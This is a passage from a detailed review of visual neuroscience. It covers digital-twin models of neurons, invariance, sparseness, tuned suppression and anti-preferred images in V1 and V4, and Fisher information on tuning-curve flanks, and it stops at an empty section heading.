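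Ding and colleagues tested the two-part description by building new images from it. When they kept the fixed part of the MEI and filled the rest with random pieces of the neuron's preferred texture, the response was 86 per cent of that to the original varied images. When they treated the whole receptive field as movable texture, it was 31 per cent. Blanking out the fixed part of the MEI lowered the response to 74 per cent, and blanking out the variable part lowered it to 33 per cent. The variable part thus provides most of the drive, which would be hard to guess from an MEI because both parts look equally definite in it.

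Ding and colleagues selected most of the tested neurons for their high diversity, but a further test on randomly selected, well-predicted neurons gave consistent results. The mouse's visual system also keeps differences between images that one neuron's response doesn't show. A simple classifier using the activity of the V1 population could tell two of a neuron's varied images apart with a median accuracy of 80 per cent, where chance is 50.

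The two-part structure may help mice find the edges of objects. Ding and colleagues ran the twins on more than a million crops from photographs of birds in which people had marked each bird's outline. In the crops that excited a neuron most, the border between bird and background tended to line up with the border between the neuron's two parts. For about three-quarters of the neurons, the variable part also preferred finer detail than the fixed part.

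They then replaced each bird and its background with gratings. Of the V1 neurons, 99 per cent responded most to a crop containing a border, while most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a crop filled by one grating. The variable part lined up with the side that had the finer stripes, whether that was the bird or the background. The two sides of the preferred border differed only in stripe fineness for 39 per cent of the V1 neurons, only in orientation for 22 per cent, and in both for 38 per cent. These neurons could therefore mark the edge of an object where its texture differs from its surroundings in orientation or, more often, in fineness. In a University of Göttingen release, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, called such differences "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". The evidence for this role is mostly computational, because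 it comes from the twins' predicted responses, not from mice that had to find an object.

Hubel and Wiesel's explanation of complex cells implies that neurons gain invariance by combining less invariant inputs. Ding and colleagues looked for this in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with an electron microscopy reconstruction of its wiring. The diversity index increased by an average of 0.16 from a neuron to the neurons it connected to. For pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting, the increase was 0.14. The difference between these increases is in the predicted direction, but it is small and based on the outputs of 19 neurons.

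### One ridge or several peaks?

Two images that drive a neuron equally well need not be related by an invariance. For a complex cell, sliding the stripes turns any effective grating into any other, and the response stays high throughout. But another neuron could respond strongly to two stimuli separated by a region of weak response, which would give it two optima. Some units in artificial networks respond to several things with no visible connection.

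Generating a batch of diverse images can't show whether a neuron has one ridge or separate peaks, because pushing images apart can spread them along a ridge or send them to different peaks. Measuring responses along a path between two of the images is a better test. If the response doesn't drop along the path, the two images lie on one ridge. A drop doesn't show that they lie on separate peaks, though. Fading a grating into its half-cycle shift, for example, passes through uniform grey, where a complex cell's response is zero, even though the two gratings lie on the same ridge.

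The same question arises for neurons with a preferred category. Some neurons in the macaque temporal lobe respond more to bodies than to objects on average, yet some objects excite them strongly. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, asked whether these neurons have a separate preference for such objects or whether the objects share something with bodies. They recorded from one posterior and one anterior body-selective region, and each electrode channel picked up several neurons at once.

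They first showed the monkeys 475 images of a computer-generated macaque in various poses, and trained a model on these images alone to predict each channel's responses. They then used the model to choose objects from a set of 6,857, including those predicted to excite a channel most and least, and recorded the responses. The predictions correlated significantly with the responses to objects in 93.7 per cent of posterior channels and 95.3 per cent of anterior ones. The features that explain a channel's response to bodies must therefore also explain part of its response to objects. A significant correlation can still be weak, so other influences remain possible.

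To find the shared features, Lappe and colleagues used the weights in the model. The model describes an image by a list a of feature strengths, computed by a network trained on photographs, and predicts the response as the sum of each strength multiplied by the channel's weight w for that feature. Given an object that excites the channel, the method finds the body image most similar to it after multiplying every feature by its weight, so that features irrelevant to the channel hardly count. Each feature i then gets a score proportional to

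a_body(i) · a_object(i) · w(i)².

The score is high only when the feature is strong in both images and is important for the channel. The method traces the high-scoring features back to the pixels that produce them and highlights those pixels in both images.

Most of the highlighted regions were body parts rather than whole bodies. Long parts of objects matched arms and shoulders, and other objects matched heads, tails or torsos. Some channels responded to compact objects, which matched images of the macaque crouching. The same object could match a leg for one channel and a torso for another. For these channels, "body" is a poor name for the preference, because a shape found in both bodies and other objects explains more of the responses.

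The method failed to find shared features for some objects that excited a channel strongly. Lappe and colleagues suggest that these neurons might prefer features that were missing from the body images, or that the model failed to capture part of their tuning. These objects are the best candidates for separate optima, but nobody has tested whether they are separate.

### Rotating the object and moving the light

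A change of viewpoint alters thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, so a neuron's tolerance to viewpoint is hard to test from a flat image. Rotating a picture of a vase in its own plane doesn't show the vase's other side, and changing the picture's brightness doesn't show the vase lit from another direction.

*Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) searches for optimal objects instead of optimal images. The search starts from a sheet or sphere made of small triangles, called a mesh. A program renders the mesh as a picture, with a fixed camera and lamp, and a model of a V4 neuron predicts the response to it. Every rendering step is differentiable, so the search can calculate how moving each corner of each triangle would change the response, and shift the corners accordingly. Extra terms penalise crumpled surfaces and triangles of very unequal size, because optimising the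 response alone can wreck the mesh.

Elumalai and colleagues tested the method on simulated cells whose preferred stimuli were known. It recovered the correct Gabor patterns, and for a complex cell the pattern's phase varied with the starting point. The objects it produced for model V4 neurons resembled the neurons' ordinary MEIs.

Once the object exists, one can rotate it or move the light while keeping everything else the same. Elumalai and colleagues did this for one model neuron. The neuron kept responding when the object was moderately rotated, but the direction of the light mattered more than one would expect for a neuron tuned to shape. Although the object's curved outline remained visible under nearly all lighting directions, the neuron responded strongly only when the light came from near the front, towards the upper right. A flat MEI combines the curve and its shading in one pattern,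 so it couldn't have shown that the curve alone is not enough to drive the neuron strongly.

This is more a demonstration than a finding about V4. The objects had no texture or colour of their own, which probably explains why they drove the model neurons less than the flat MEIs did. Elumalai and colleagues also hand-picked neurons whose MEIs looked like shapes, and did not show any of the objects to a monkey.

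### Selective neurons tolerate less change

In *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007) tested whether a neuron tuned to the right combination of features would be both selective, responding to few objects, and tolerant, responding to the object that drives it best wherever that object appears. They recorded from 94 neurons in two macaques. They measured selectivity with 213 pictures, using a sparseness index that is near 0 for a neuron that responds equally to everything and near 1 for one that responds to only a few pictures. The neurons' scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.94.

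For each neuron they took an object that drove it strongly and changed its position, size or contrast, or placed a second object beside it. They scored tolerance to the second object as

(R_pair − R_flanker) / (R_object − R_flanker),

where the flanker is an added object that evokes little response alone. If the preferred object evokes 40 spikes per second and the flanker 10, a neuron that still fires at 40 when both are present scores 1. A neuron that fires at 25, the average of the two rates, scores 0.5.

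More selective neurons were less tolerant of all four changes, with correlations between −0.3 and −0.46. Neurons in the least selective third of the range had receptive fields more than twice as wide, on average, as those in the most selective third, and scored about 1 for tolerance to a second object, compared with about 0.5. The relationship also appeared when Zoccolan and colleagues measured selectivity with gradual blends of two similar shapes, so differences in size or contrast between the 213 pictures did not cause it. But these correlations mean selectivity accounts for only about 9 to 21 per cent of the variation in tolerance, so neither reliably predicts the other.

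Zoccolan and colleagues explain the trade-off by the way neurons may build selectivity. If a neuron fires only when many features are present together, like a logical AND, losing any one of them lowers the response, whether the loss comes from a change of object or a shift in position. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (IT is inferotemporal cortex) found the same negative correlation but interpreted it more broadly. Selective neurons were sharply tuned to position, size and rotation, and also to gradual changes of shape in several directions. On this view, there is no trade-off, because the neuron has a general sharpness that affects its response to every kind of change. A neuron's tuning breadths along different directions would then be correlated, but they can still differ greatly, as in a complex cell, which is narrowly tuned for orientation and not tuned for phase.

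These results concern absolute tolerance, or how much of the firing rate remains after a change. A neuron can lose most of its response when an object moves and still prefer that object to others. If a car evokes 40 spikes per second and a cup 10 at the centre of gaze, but the car evokes 12 and the cup 3 further out, the neuron has poor absolute tolerance but still prefers the car. Zoccolan and colleagues compared the strong object with a weak one after each change and found that the preference rarely reversed. Among the most selective neurons, it reversed in 15 per cent of position tests, 23 per cent of contrast tests and no size tests. The reversals were usually small and probably reflected noise, since they tended to occur where both responses were already weak. Whether a neuron counts as invariant to a change depends on whether one compares its firing rates or its ranking of stimuli.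 Ding and colleagues note that their definition, which is based on rates, may need replacing in higher visual areas.

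## What do a neuron's weak and suppressed responses reveal?

Many stimuli may drive a neuron nearly as well as its optimal stimulus, but most of what an animal sees does not. Those other stimuli evoke responses too. A neuron's response distribution describes how often it gives each level of response over a large set of stimuli. The optimal stimulus identifies only the top of this distribution. The other responses could cluster near the baseline, spread evenly up to the peak, or extend below the baseline.

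### Two measures of sparseness

A neuron that responds strongly to a few stimuli and weakly to the rest has high lifetime sparseness. In *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997) measured this with an index that Treves and Rolls had introduced earlier:

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²),

where r stands for the neuron's firing rates to the n stimuli in the set. The index is 1 if every stimulus evokes the same rate and 1/n if only one stimulus evokes any spikes, so a low value means a sparse neuron.

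Suppose two neurons have the same optimal image and the same peak rate of 50 spikes per second, but respond differently to four other images. The first neuron fires 0 spikes per second to all four. Its mean rate across the five images is 10, the square of the mean is 100, and the mean of the squared rates is 500, so a, the ratio of the last two numbers, is 0.20. The second neuron fires 30, 20, 15 and 10 spikes per second to the other four images. Its mean rate is 25, the square of the mean is 625, and the mean of the squared rates is 825, so a is 0.76.

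Recent studies often use skewness instead, which measures how lopsided a distribution is:

skewness = mean of (r − r̄)³ / σ³,

where r̄ is the mean rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rates. A distribution with equal tails on both sides has a skewness of 0, and a long upper tail makes the value positive. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and so does a neuron that fires at one fixed rate to about 15 per cent of stimuli and not at all to the others.

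The two measures treat the baseline differently, as a third invented neuron shows.

| Neuron | Responses to five images | Index a | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Graded | 50, 30, 20, 15, 10 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| Sparse, with a baseline of 20 | 50, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.82 | 1.5 |

The third neuron responds to only one image, yet it is the least sparse of the three by the index a. Its skewness equals the first neuron's, because adding a constant to every response doesn't change the skewness.

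The baseline matters as much in real neurons. Rolls and colleagues describe two face cells that scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the index a. When they subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate and set negative results to zero, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.35, so the cell that had looked broader now looked sparser. They gave more weight to the uncorrected index, partly because the corrected one is misleading for a neuron that some stimuli suppress.

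Neither measure can show suppression by itself. With all orientations counted equally often, the hypothetical narrow, broad and suppressed V1 neurons from earlier have skewnesses of about 2.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The last two values are close, even though the suppressed neuron fires below its baseline for every grating tilted by more than 58°, over a third of all orientations, and the broad neuron never does. Finding suppression therefore requires comparing the responses directly with the baseline.

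### How much a weak response can tell

A weak response can identify a stimulus as well as a strong one can, if weak responses are rare. Rolls and colleagues measured this by calculating, for each stimulus s,

I(s) = Σ P(r|s) · log₂[P(r|s) / P(r)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses r, P(r|s) is the probability of response r when s is shown, and P(r) is its probability over the whole set. The result is in bits, and it is large when s evokes responses that the other stimuli seldom evoke.

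If a noiseless neuron fires to one of 20 equally likely faces and is silent for the others, its firing carries log₂20, or 4.3 bits, which is enough to identify the face. Its silence carries only 0.07 bits, and the average over all 20 faces is 0.29 bits. The average is the same for a neuron that fires equally to 19 faces and is silent for one, but then silence carries 4.3 bits and firing carries 0.07. A neuron with a baseline firing rate could signal one face by raising its rate and another by lowering it, with no change for the other 18. It would carry 0.57 bits on average, about twice as much as either of the other neurons.

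Rolls and colleagues recorded from 14 face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of one macaque while showing it 23 faces and 42 other images. They showed each image 8 to 10 times and counted spikes between 100 and 600 milliseconds after it appeared. One neuron fired strongly to 19 of 20 faces and did not respond to the other. Its responses carried 3.1 bits of information about that face and at most 0.5 bits about any of the others. Knowing only which face made this neuron fire most would therefore not reveal which face its responses were most informative about.

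Another neuron preferred three faces in profile, and its responses carried 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 bits about them. But its information about each face, plotted against its firing rate, formed a C-shaped curve. The neuron carried little information about faces that evoked close to its average rate, and more about faces that evoked rates well above or below it. When Rolls and colleagues added the non-face images, the average rate dropped from 54 to 31 spikes per second. Most of the non-face images evoked rates below this new average, and the neuron now carried information about them too. The information in a response therefore depends on which other stimuli are in the set.

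Across the neurons, low firing rates carried a much larger fraction of the information than high ones, partly because low rates were more common and partly because responses varied more at intermediate and high rates. This is the information available in principle, and Rolls and colleagues point out that the neurons receiving these signals may or may not be able to use responses below the average. A rate below a neuron's average is also not necessarily suppressed. The neuron that preferred profiles had a baseline of 20 spikes per second, and only some non-face images lowered its rate slightly below this.

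### Is suppression specific to particular stimuli?

Inhibition is a standard part of models of the visual cortex, often in the form of normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. In the simplest version, the pool includes neurons with all kinds of preferences, so any image that activates the area will inhibit the neuron. If this were the only inhibition, a neuron's weakest responses would reveal little about it that its optimal stimulus doesn't. Tuned suppression is different because particular features lower the response more than others do.

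Evidence for tuned suppression goes back decades. In cross-orientation suppression, a V1 neuron responds less to a grating at its preferred orientation when a second grating is laid over it at right angles. This experiment doesn't need a high baseline firing rate, because the preferred grating provides the firing that the second one reduces. Ringach and colleagues (2002) found that in macaque V1, suppression by non-optimal stimuli correlates with how selective a neuron's tuning is. Other groups found suppression by stripes too fine or too coarse for the neuron, and Tamura and colleagues (2004) reported suppression tuned to natural images in inferotemporal cortex.

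Most of these experiments varied one or two properties of a stimulus or used a small set of images. With digital twins, researchers can search a far larger set, in which many properties vary at once, for the stimuli that a neuron responds to least.

### The bottom of the range in V1 and V4

Karantzas and colleagues used digital twins to rank 1.2 million photographs for each macaque neuron, and calculated the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses. In both V1 and V4, neurons ranged continuously from those that fired strongly to very few photographs to those whose responses spread almost evenly above and below the middle. The skewness of predicted responses correlated moderately with that of recorded responses to test images, at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, though the recorded values came from far fewer images (75 in V1).

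For convenience, they called a neuron non-sparse if its skewness was below 2, although one sentence in their paper mistakenly reverses the inequality. By this criterion, 315 of the 443 well-modelled V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 in V4 were non-sparse.

Neurons with high baselines tended to have low skewness. They also had higher median responses to photographs, so their responses fluctuated around the baseline instead of rising from it. The relationship between baseline and skewness is partly unavoidable, since the responses of a neuron that hardly fires at rest can't fall far below its baseline. Neurons with low baselines varied widely in skewness, probably because some prefer features common in photographs and others prefer rare ones.

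To see what suppresses the non-sparse neurons, Karantzas and colleagues took each neuron's lowest-ranked photographs and synthesised a least exciting input (LEI) for it. The images had a clear structure. In V1, the least exciting patterns differed from the most exciting ones in orientation, stripe width, phase and texture, often in several of these at once, and were not simply the preferred grating turned by 90°. In V4, they showed contours, colour combinations and textures as distinctive as those in the most exciting images.

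Standard models of V1 neurons don't predict this. A simple cell modelled as a single filter responds least to its preferred pattern shifted by half a cycle, because this shift makes the filter's output as negative as possible. An energy-model complex cell gives its lowest response, zero, to any image that neither of its filters responds to, and these images need not have anything in common. When Karantzas and colleagues simulated both types on 200,000 images, the simple cell's least exciting images were phase-shifted copies of its preferred pattern, and the complex cell's had no coherent pattern.

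They also tested whether the images that evoked a neuron's weakest responses resemble one another, using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. For each neuron, they compared the ten weakest images with each other and with random images, and did the same for the ten strongest. In V4, the images within each set were significantly more alike than expected by chance for all 168 non-sparse neurons. In V1, this held for the strongest images in 293 of 315 neurons and for the weakest in 281.

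### A scale between two extremes

If some features excite a neuron and others suppress it, one might be able to predict its response to any image from how similar the image is to each extreme. Karantzas and colleagues tested this in V4 by giving each of about 200,000 images two coordinates, its DreamSim similarity to the neuron's most exciting image, s₊, and to its least exciting image, s₋. They then fitted a plane to the twin's predicted responses:

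r ≈ b₀ + b₁s₊ + b₂s₋.

For many non-sparse neurons, the predicted response rose smoothly with s₊ and fell with s₋. The fit explained on average 23 per cent of the variance in the responses of non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. Replacing both the most and least exciting images with random images reduced these figures to 4 and 2 per cent. For non-sparse neurons, replacing either image alone also made the fit worse. For sparse neurons, replacing only the least exciting image made almost no difference.

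Karantzas and colleagues compare this scale with the axis code for faces, and describe V4 responses as well approximated by the two similarities. That description is generous, because the fit leaves more than three-quarters of the variance unexplained even though the twin's responses have no noise. DreamSim may partly explain the poor fit, since it compares images by features that V4 neurons may not use. The fit was even worse in V1. But the controls support the narrower claim that the least exciting image adds information about how a non-sparse neuron responds to other images.

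Karantzas and colleagues also found this pattern in eight mice. They recorded from V1 and two neighbouring areas, LM and LI, and obtained usable twins for 999 of 1,074 neurons. Skewness again varied continuously and fell as the baseline rose, and the least exciting images again shared visible features. These features differed between the species, as expected given how differently the two animals see.

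### Testing the suppressing images in living neurons

For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the test image with the lowest predicted response and checked how it ranked among the recorded responses. For non-sparse neurons, this image usually ranked near the bottom and evoked a response below baseline. The test was limited because they did not show the monkeys the images from the large collections that the twins predicted would be least exciting.

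Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in V4 in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They recorded from two macaques with 96-electrode grids, showing each image for about 100 milliseconds and then a grey screen for the same time. They trained a network on responses from about ten sessions per animal, reduced it to a compact model for each neuron, and used each model to rank 500,000 photographs by predicted response. In a later session, they showed the monkeys the 10 or 12 photographs at each end of a model's ranking, along with about 750 random ones. They called the lowest-ranked images "anti-preferred".

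The median response to a neuron's preferred images was above its response to 98.5 per cent of the random images, while the median response to its anti-preferred images was above its response to only 5.5 per cent of them. A perfect model choosing the lowest ten of 500,000 photographs would have come closer to zero, so the models found images that evoked weak responses but not the weakest. Noise in the recordings must also account for some of the gap, because each image appeared only a handful of times.

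Gondur and colleagues expected a blank grey screen to evoke the weakest response. Instead, neurons fired less during an anti-preferred image than during the blank screen that followed it. This is good evidence for suppression, but the blank screen is an imperfect baseline, since a neuron released from suppression might briefly fire above its resting rate and exaggerate the difference. Karantzas and colleagues showed 300 milliseconds of grey before each trial, which would avoid this problem. However, the images within a trial followed one another without a break, so the response to each could include some effect of the previous one.

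In the same test, photographs and synthesised images chosen to excite a neuron drove the real neurons about equally well, but photographs chosen to suppress a neuron lowered firing rates significantly more than synthesised images did. An LEI is therefore a less reliable guide to a V4 neuron than an MEI, at least for the models that Gondur and colleagues used.

### Two tails

The 219 V4 neurons that Gondur and colleagues analysed had a median response skewness of 0.87. In data published by other laboratories, the median was 0.41 for V4, 1.17 for V1 and 0.69 for inferotemporal cortex. Gondur and colleagues describe these response distributions as two-tailed, with some images evoking responses well above the usual level and others well below it.

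Each electrode used by Gondur and colleagues may have picked up spikes from several neurons, which could produce an artificial two-tailed distribution. If one neuron prefers red patches and its neighbour prefers curves, their combined response will be less skewed than either neuron's own. Gondur and colleagues give two replies. First, V4 neurons that another group recorded with probes that separate single neurons better had a median skewness of 1.38, and those that fired more than 15 spikes per second had 0.85, almost the same as Gondur and colleagues' own figure. Second, adding up the responses of three very skewed artificial units gave an average skewness of 1.87, still far above that of V4, and the images that drove the combined units least had no visible features in common.

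Noise can also explain the dependence on firing rate. That group showed each image only once, so the measured skewness includes noise, and Poisson noise has a skewness of 1/√m when the average count is m spikes. In a 100-millisecond window, a neuron firing 8.8 spikes per second averages 0.88 spikes, and noise alone would give a skewness of about 1.1. The high values for slow-firing neurons are therefore weak evidence of selectivity, and the values for fast-firing neurons are more trustworthy.

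Many artificial units cannot have two tails because their last step is a rectifier, which replaces every negative number with zero. In ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, the median skewness after this step rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle one and 4.43 in a late one. Units in another network, NASNetMobile, had a median of 0.44. This is probably because the network keeps adding up signals from earlier layers, which raises most inputs to the rectifier well above zero, so it changes few of them.

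### Can one predict what suppresses a neuron from what excites it?

For an idealised V1 neuron tuned only to orientation, a researcher could work out the most suppressive stimulus from the optimal one. If the neuron prefers vertical gratings, a horizontal grating suppresses it most.

Gondur and colleagues tested whether this holds in V4. They described each model neuron's preferred and anti-preferred images by 34 statistics, such as contrast, brightness, colour and the amount of curvature. For each neuron, they then compared the group of neurons with the most similar preferred images to the group with the most similar anti-preferred images. The overlap between the two groups was large in a simulated population of orientation-tuned V1 neurons. In the V4 models, it was small and hardly changed when they shuffled the pairings at random. Two V4 neurons with similar preferred images will therefore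 probably have different anti-preferred images.

No single statistic separated preferred from anti-preferred images across the population either. A feature was about as likely to excite a neuron as to suppress one. This was true even of contrast, although many visual neurons respond more to higher contrast. Karantzas and colleagues inspected their images and also found no consistent opposition in orientation or any other property.

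The two groups disagree about how much neurons share their preferences. Karantzas and colleagues took the 15 images that evoked the strongest responses in each neuron and the 15 that evoked the weakest, and looked at how other neurons in the same area responded to them. These images were more likely than random ones to evoke very strong or very weak responses, including in neurons from the other monkey. The group concluded that the preferred and anti-preferred features of neurons in an area come from a common set. Gondur and colleagues ran a similar comparison and concluded that V4 neurons do not share preferred images, although some neurons' anti-preferred images came close to being other neurons' preferred ones.

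These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Karantzas and colleagues averaged over the population and compared the result with random images, so a modest tendency would show up. Gondur and colleagues looked for close matches between particular neurons, which could be rare even if such a tendency exists. Each study had only about 200 V4 neurons, and Gondur and colleagues warn that their result could change with more neurons.

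### What the second extreme adds

If the suppressing images can't be inferred from the exciting ones, measuring a neuron's responses to both should improve predictions of how it responds to other images. Gondur and colleagues tested this by training new networks to imitate their V4 model neurons from a limited number of images. With fewer than about 5,000 images, training on a mixture of the most and least exciting images gave better predictions than training on random ones. Training on only the most exciting images, or only the least exciting, was worse than random. With enough images, the random set gave better predictions than the mixture, as one would expect, because it resembles the test images.

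They then gave people the same problem. For each of 100 pairs of images, volunteers chose the one they thought would evoke the stronger response from a V4 model neuron, then learned whether they were right. Beforehand, they saw 36 preferred images, 36 anti-preferred images, 18 of each, or none. They were right 80.5 per cent of the time on average. Those who had seen both kinds did best, while those who had seen only preferred images did about as well as those who had seen no examples.

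That comparison is strong evidence against describing a V4 neuron by its preferred images alone, although feedback probably helped the volunteers without examples to catch up. When the task used units from ResNet50 instead, preferred images alone helped as much as both kinds together. The test used model neurons throughout because the recorded responses were too noisy for people to predict.

Gondur and colleagues also argue that anti-preferred features let a population of neurons encode more information. They trained a small network to recognise objects from the responses of their V4 models, using either the full responses or only the part above a threshold. The thresholded population needed 2.5 times as many neurons to match the full one's accuracy. For ResNet50 units, taken before the rectifier, it needed only 1.6 times as many. In the noiseless example of 20 faces, adding a suppressing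 face to an exciting one also doubled the information. However, a neuron needs a high baseline firing rate to signal by falling silent, and spikes consume energy.

### Objections and replies

Most of what is known about the least exciting images comes from models. Karantzas and colleagues report that their models accurately predicted both strong and weak responses in non-sparse neurons, and that separately trained models agreed on which images excited a neuron least. But models trained on the same recordings can share errors, so the test that Gondur and colleagues ran in living neurons is stronger evidence. That test covers only V4, and no comparable test exists for the images that suppress V1 neurons.

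A reviewer of the paper by Karantzas and colleagues pointed out that giving all images the same norm controls for contrast mainly if neurons respond linearly. Karantzas and colleagues agreed, and added that contrast may still affect the suppressed responses in particular. The images chosen by Gondur and colleagues showed no general difference in contrast, so contrast is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could matter for individual neurons.

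The same reviewer doubted the V4 results because the method captured only about half of the V4 neurons. Karantzas and colleagues attributed the failures to the complexity of V4 tuning and to information their models lacked, such as what surrounded each image and what came before it. They defended the findings by saying that they had analysed only well-modelled neurons. That defence applies to those 205 neurons, but it leaves open whether the remaining 189 also have two extremes. Model accuracy correlated only weakly with skewness, so at least the selection did not systematically exclude sparse neurons.

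The reviewer also objected that tuned suppression was already known, citing Tamura and colleagues, and doubted that the term "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance. Karantzas and colleagues added the citation and said that their contribution was a broader principle, that each area has a set of feature combinations that supplies both the exciting and the suppressing features of its neurons. The reviewer accepted the revision. The objection is fair about the existence of tuned suppression, and the two groups agree least about the broader principle. The new studies' findings on how common and varied the suppressing features are among neurons responding to photographs are better supported.

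Neither study shows what causes the suppression. Inhibitory neurons tuned to the suppressing features could cause it, and Karantzas and colleagues note that wiring maps of mouse and fly brains show inhibitory neurons connecting to quite specific targets. But a neuron's firing rate would also fall if an image reduced the excitation that normally maintains its baseline, and spike recordings can't distinguish these two causes.

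### Where the optimum leaves out least

Sparse neurons come closest to the traditional picture of a feature detector. They fire near their baseline for most images, and since that baseline is usually low, their firing can hardly drop below it. The twins that Karantzas and colleagues built could predict which test image would excite a sparse neuron most, but the image they predicted would excite it least was equally likely to fall anywhere in the recorded ranking, because sparse neurons had no distinct weakest response. For these neurons, which made up 29 per cent of the well-modelled sample in V1 and 18 per cent in V4, the optimal stimulus leaves out little about suppression.

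The optimal stimulus can still leave out tuning breadth and invariance, and even a one-tailed unit can be easier to predict when the training images include those that excite it least. For rectified ResNet50 units, Gondur and colleagues found that training on the most exciting images alone worked better than training on random ones, the opposite of the result for V4. Adding the least exciting images still improved the predictions substantially. They explain this with the example of a unit that detects dogs. A model trained only on pictures of dogs might learn how the response varies with breed, size and fur, but not that the unit ignores cats, aeroplanes and fruit.

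## Why can the flanks of a tuning curve carry more information than its peak?

A neuron's weaker responses also matter because they often distinguish similar stimuli best. Suppose a V1 neuron has no baseline firing and a bell-shaped tuning curve of width 20°, and fires 10 spikes on average to a vertical grating. When the grating tilts from 0° to 2°, the average count falls from 10 to 9.95. When it tilts from 28° to 30°, the count falls from 3.75 to 3.25, a change ten times as large. The noise is also smaller on the flank. If the counts are Poisson, their standard deviation is 3.2 spikes at the peak and 1.9 at 28°.

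The difference comes from the slope of the curve, which is zero at the peak and steep on the flanks.

### Fisher information

Fisher information combines slope and noise in one number. Let p(r|s) be the probability that the neuron fires r spikes when the stimulus is s. Then

J(s) = E[(∂/∂s log p(r|s))²],

where E is the average over all the responses that s can evoke. The derivative is how quickly the probability of a response changes as the stimulus moves. If a slightly different stimulus would produce almost the same responses with almost the same probabilities, J is small.

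An estimate of the stimulus s from the response is unbiased if it is correct on average for every value of s. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least 1/J(s), so its standard deviation is at least 1/√J(s).

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² for every stimulus, and f(s) is the mean response. Then log p(r|s) is −(r − f(s))²/2σ² plus a constant, and its derivative is (r − f(s))·f′(s)/σ². The average of (r − f(s))² is σ², so squaring and averaging gives

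J(s) = f′(s)²/σ².

For Poisson counts, log p(r|s) = r log f(s) − f(s) − log r!, and the derivative is (r − f(s))·f′(s)/f(s). The variance is now f(s), so

J(s) = f′(s)²/f(s).

Both formulas are the squared slope divided by the variance, so both give zero at the peak. Fisher information is also zero there for other kinds of noise, as long as the stimulus affects the response only through the mean rate, because the chain rule then gives a factor of f′(s)². An optimal stimulus inside the range tested is a peak along every dimension, so the neuron's response to it carries no Fisher information about a small change in any property of the stimulus. The exception is a neuron whose noise level is still changing with the stimulus at the peak, because the amount of variation then carries some information.

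*Neural Correlates of Learning Pure Tones or Natural Sounds* applied the Poisson version of these formulas to recordings from neurons in auditory cortex. *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, a study of macaque V1, fitted one curve to each neuron's mean response and another to its variance, which avoids assuming that the mean and variance are equal.

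### A worked example

The V1 neuron's tuning curve is f(s) = A exp(−s²/2w²), with A = 10 spikes and w = 20°. Its slope is f′(s) = −(s/w²)·f(s). With constant noise,

J(s) = (A²/σ²w⁴)·s²·exp(−s²/w²),

which is largest at s = w, where the curve is steepest. With Poisson noise,

J(s) = (A/w⁴)·s²·exp(−s²/2w²),

which is largest at s = √2·w, or about 1.41w. The best place lies beyond the steepest point because the variance keeps falling as the neuron fires less, and for a while this more than makes up for the gentler slope. The maximum is 2A/(e·w²), where e ≈ 2.718.

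| Tilt from the peak | Mean spike count | Fisher information (per square degree) | Smallest error of an unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0 | no finite limit |
| 10° | 8.8 | 0.0055 | 13.5° |
| 20° | 6.1 | 0.0152 | 8.1° |
| 28° | 3.8 | 0.0184 | 7.4° |
| 40° | 1.4 | 0.0135 | 8.6° |
| 60° | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 20° |

An error of 7.4° is large, but information from independent neurons adds up. The probability of their joint response is the product of their separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the cross terms in the squared derivative of that sum average to zero. A hundred independent neurons with this tuning curve have 100 times the information at 28°, which reduces the best possible error to 0.74°.

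Baseline firing raises the lowest achievable error and moves the most informative orientation closer to the neuron's preferred one. If the neuron fires 1 extra spike on average at every orientation, the information maximum moves from 28° to 26° away from the preferred orientation, and the lowest error rises to 8.2°. With 10 extra spikes, the maximum is at 22° and the lowest error is 13.1°. The baseline adds variance without adding slope. As it grows, the variance becomes nearly constant across orientations, so the maximum approaches w.

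The Poisson formula divides by the mean, so a given slope provides the most information where the neuron fires least. The invented face cell from earlier, which fires 20 + 3u spikes per second when the mouth width is average, has the same slope everywhere along u. A one-second count from it carries 9/35 ≈ 0.26 units of information about u at the cell's favoured extreme, u = 5, and 9/5 = 1.8 units at the opposite extreme, u = −5, seven times as much.

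Suppression can help for the same reason. At a tilt of 75°, the invented broad neuron has a steeper tuning slope and a lower firing rate with suppression than without it. Its one-second spike count then carries about 18 times the Fisher information, and the best possible error falls from 31° to 7°.

### Why zero information does not mean no information

The bound that Fisher information sets on error applies only to unbiased estimates, so zero information at the peak doesn't mean that errors there are unlimited. An orientation estimate can never be off by more than 90°. Someone who always guesses "vertical" makes no error when the grating is vertical, but the guess is biased at every other orientation.

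The bias is a practical problem when studying a single neuron. Butts's talk *Simple Measures of Visual Encoding vs. Information Theory* compared Fisher information with the actual errors of an estimate from one wind-sensitive cricket neuron. The two disagreed, which Butts attributes to bias in the estimate. Butts used only half of the tuning curve, because a single neuron with a symmetric tuning curve gives the same response to stimuli at equal distances on either side of its peak.

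A strong response shows that the stimulus is probably near the neuron's optimum, but it is a poor guide to small differences around that optimum. Fisher information measures only how precisely such small differences can be told apart. A measure that counts every reduction in uncertainty can be highest at the peak when the neurons are few and noisy.

### Which neurons contribute most to a fine judgement?

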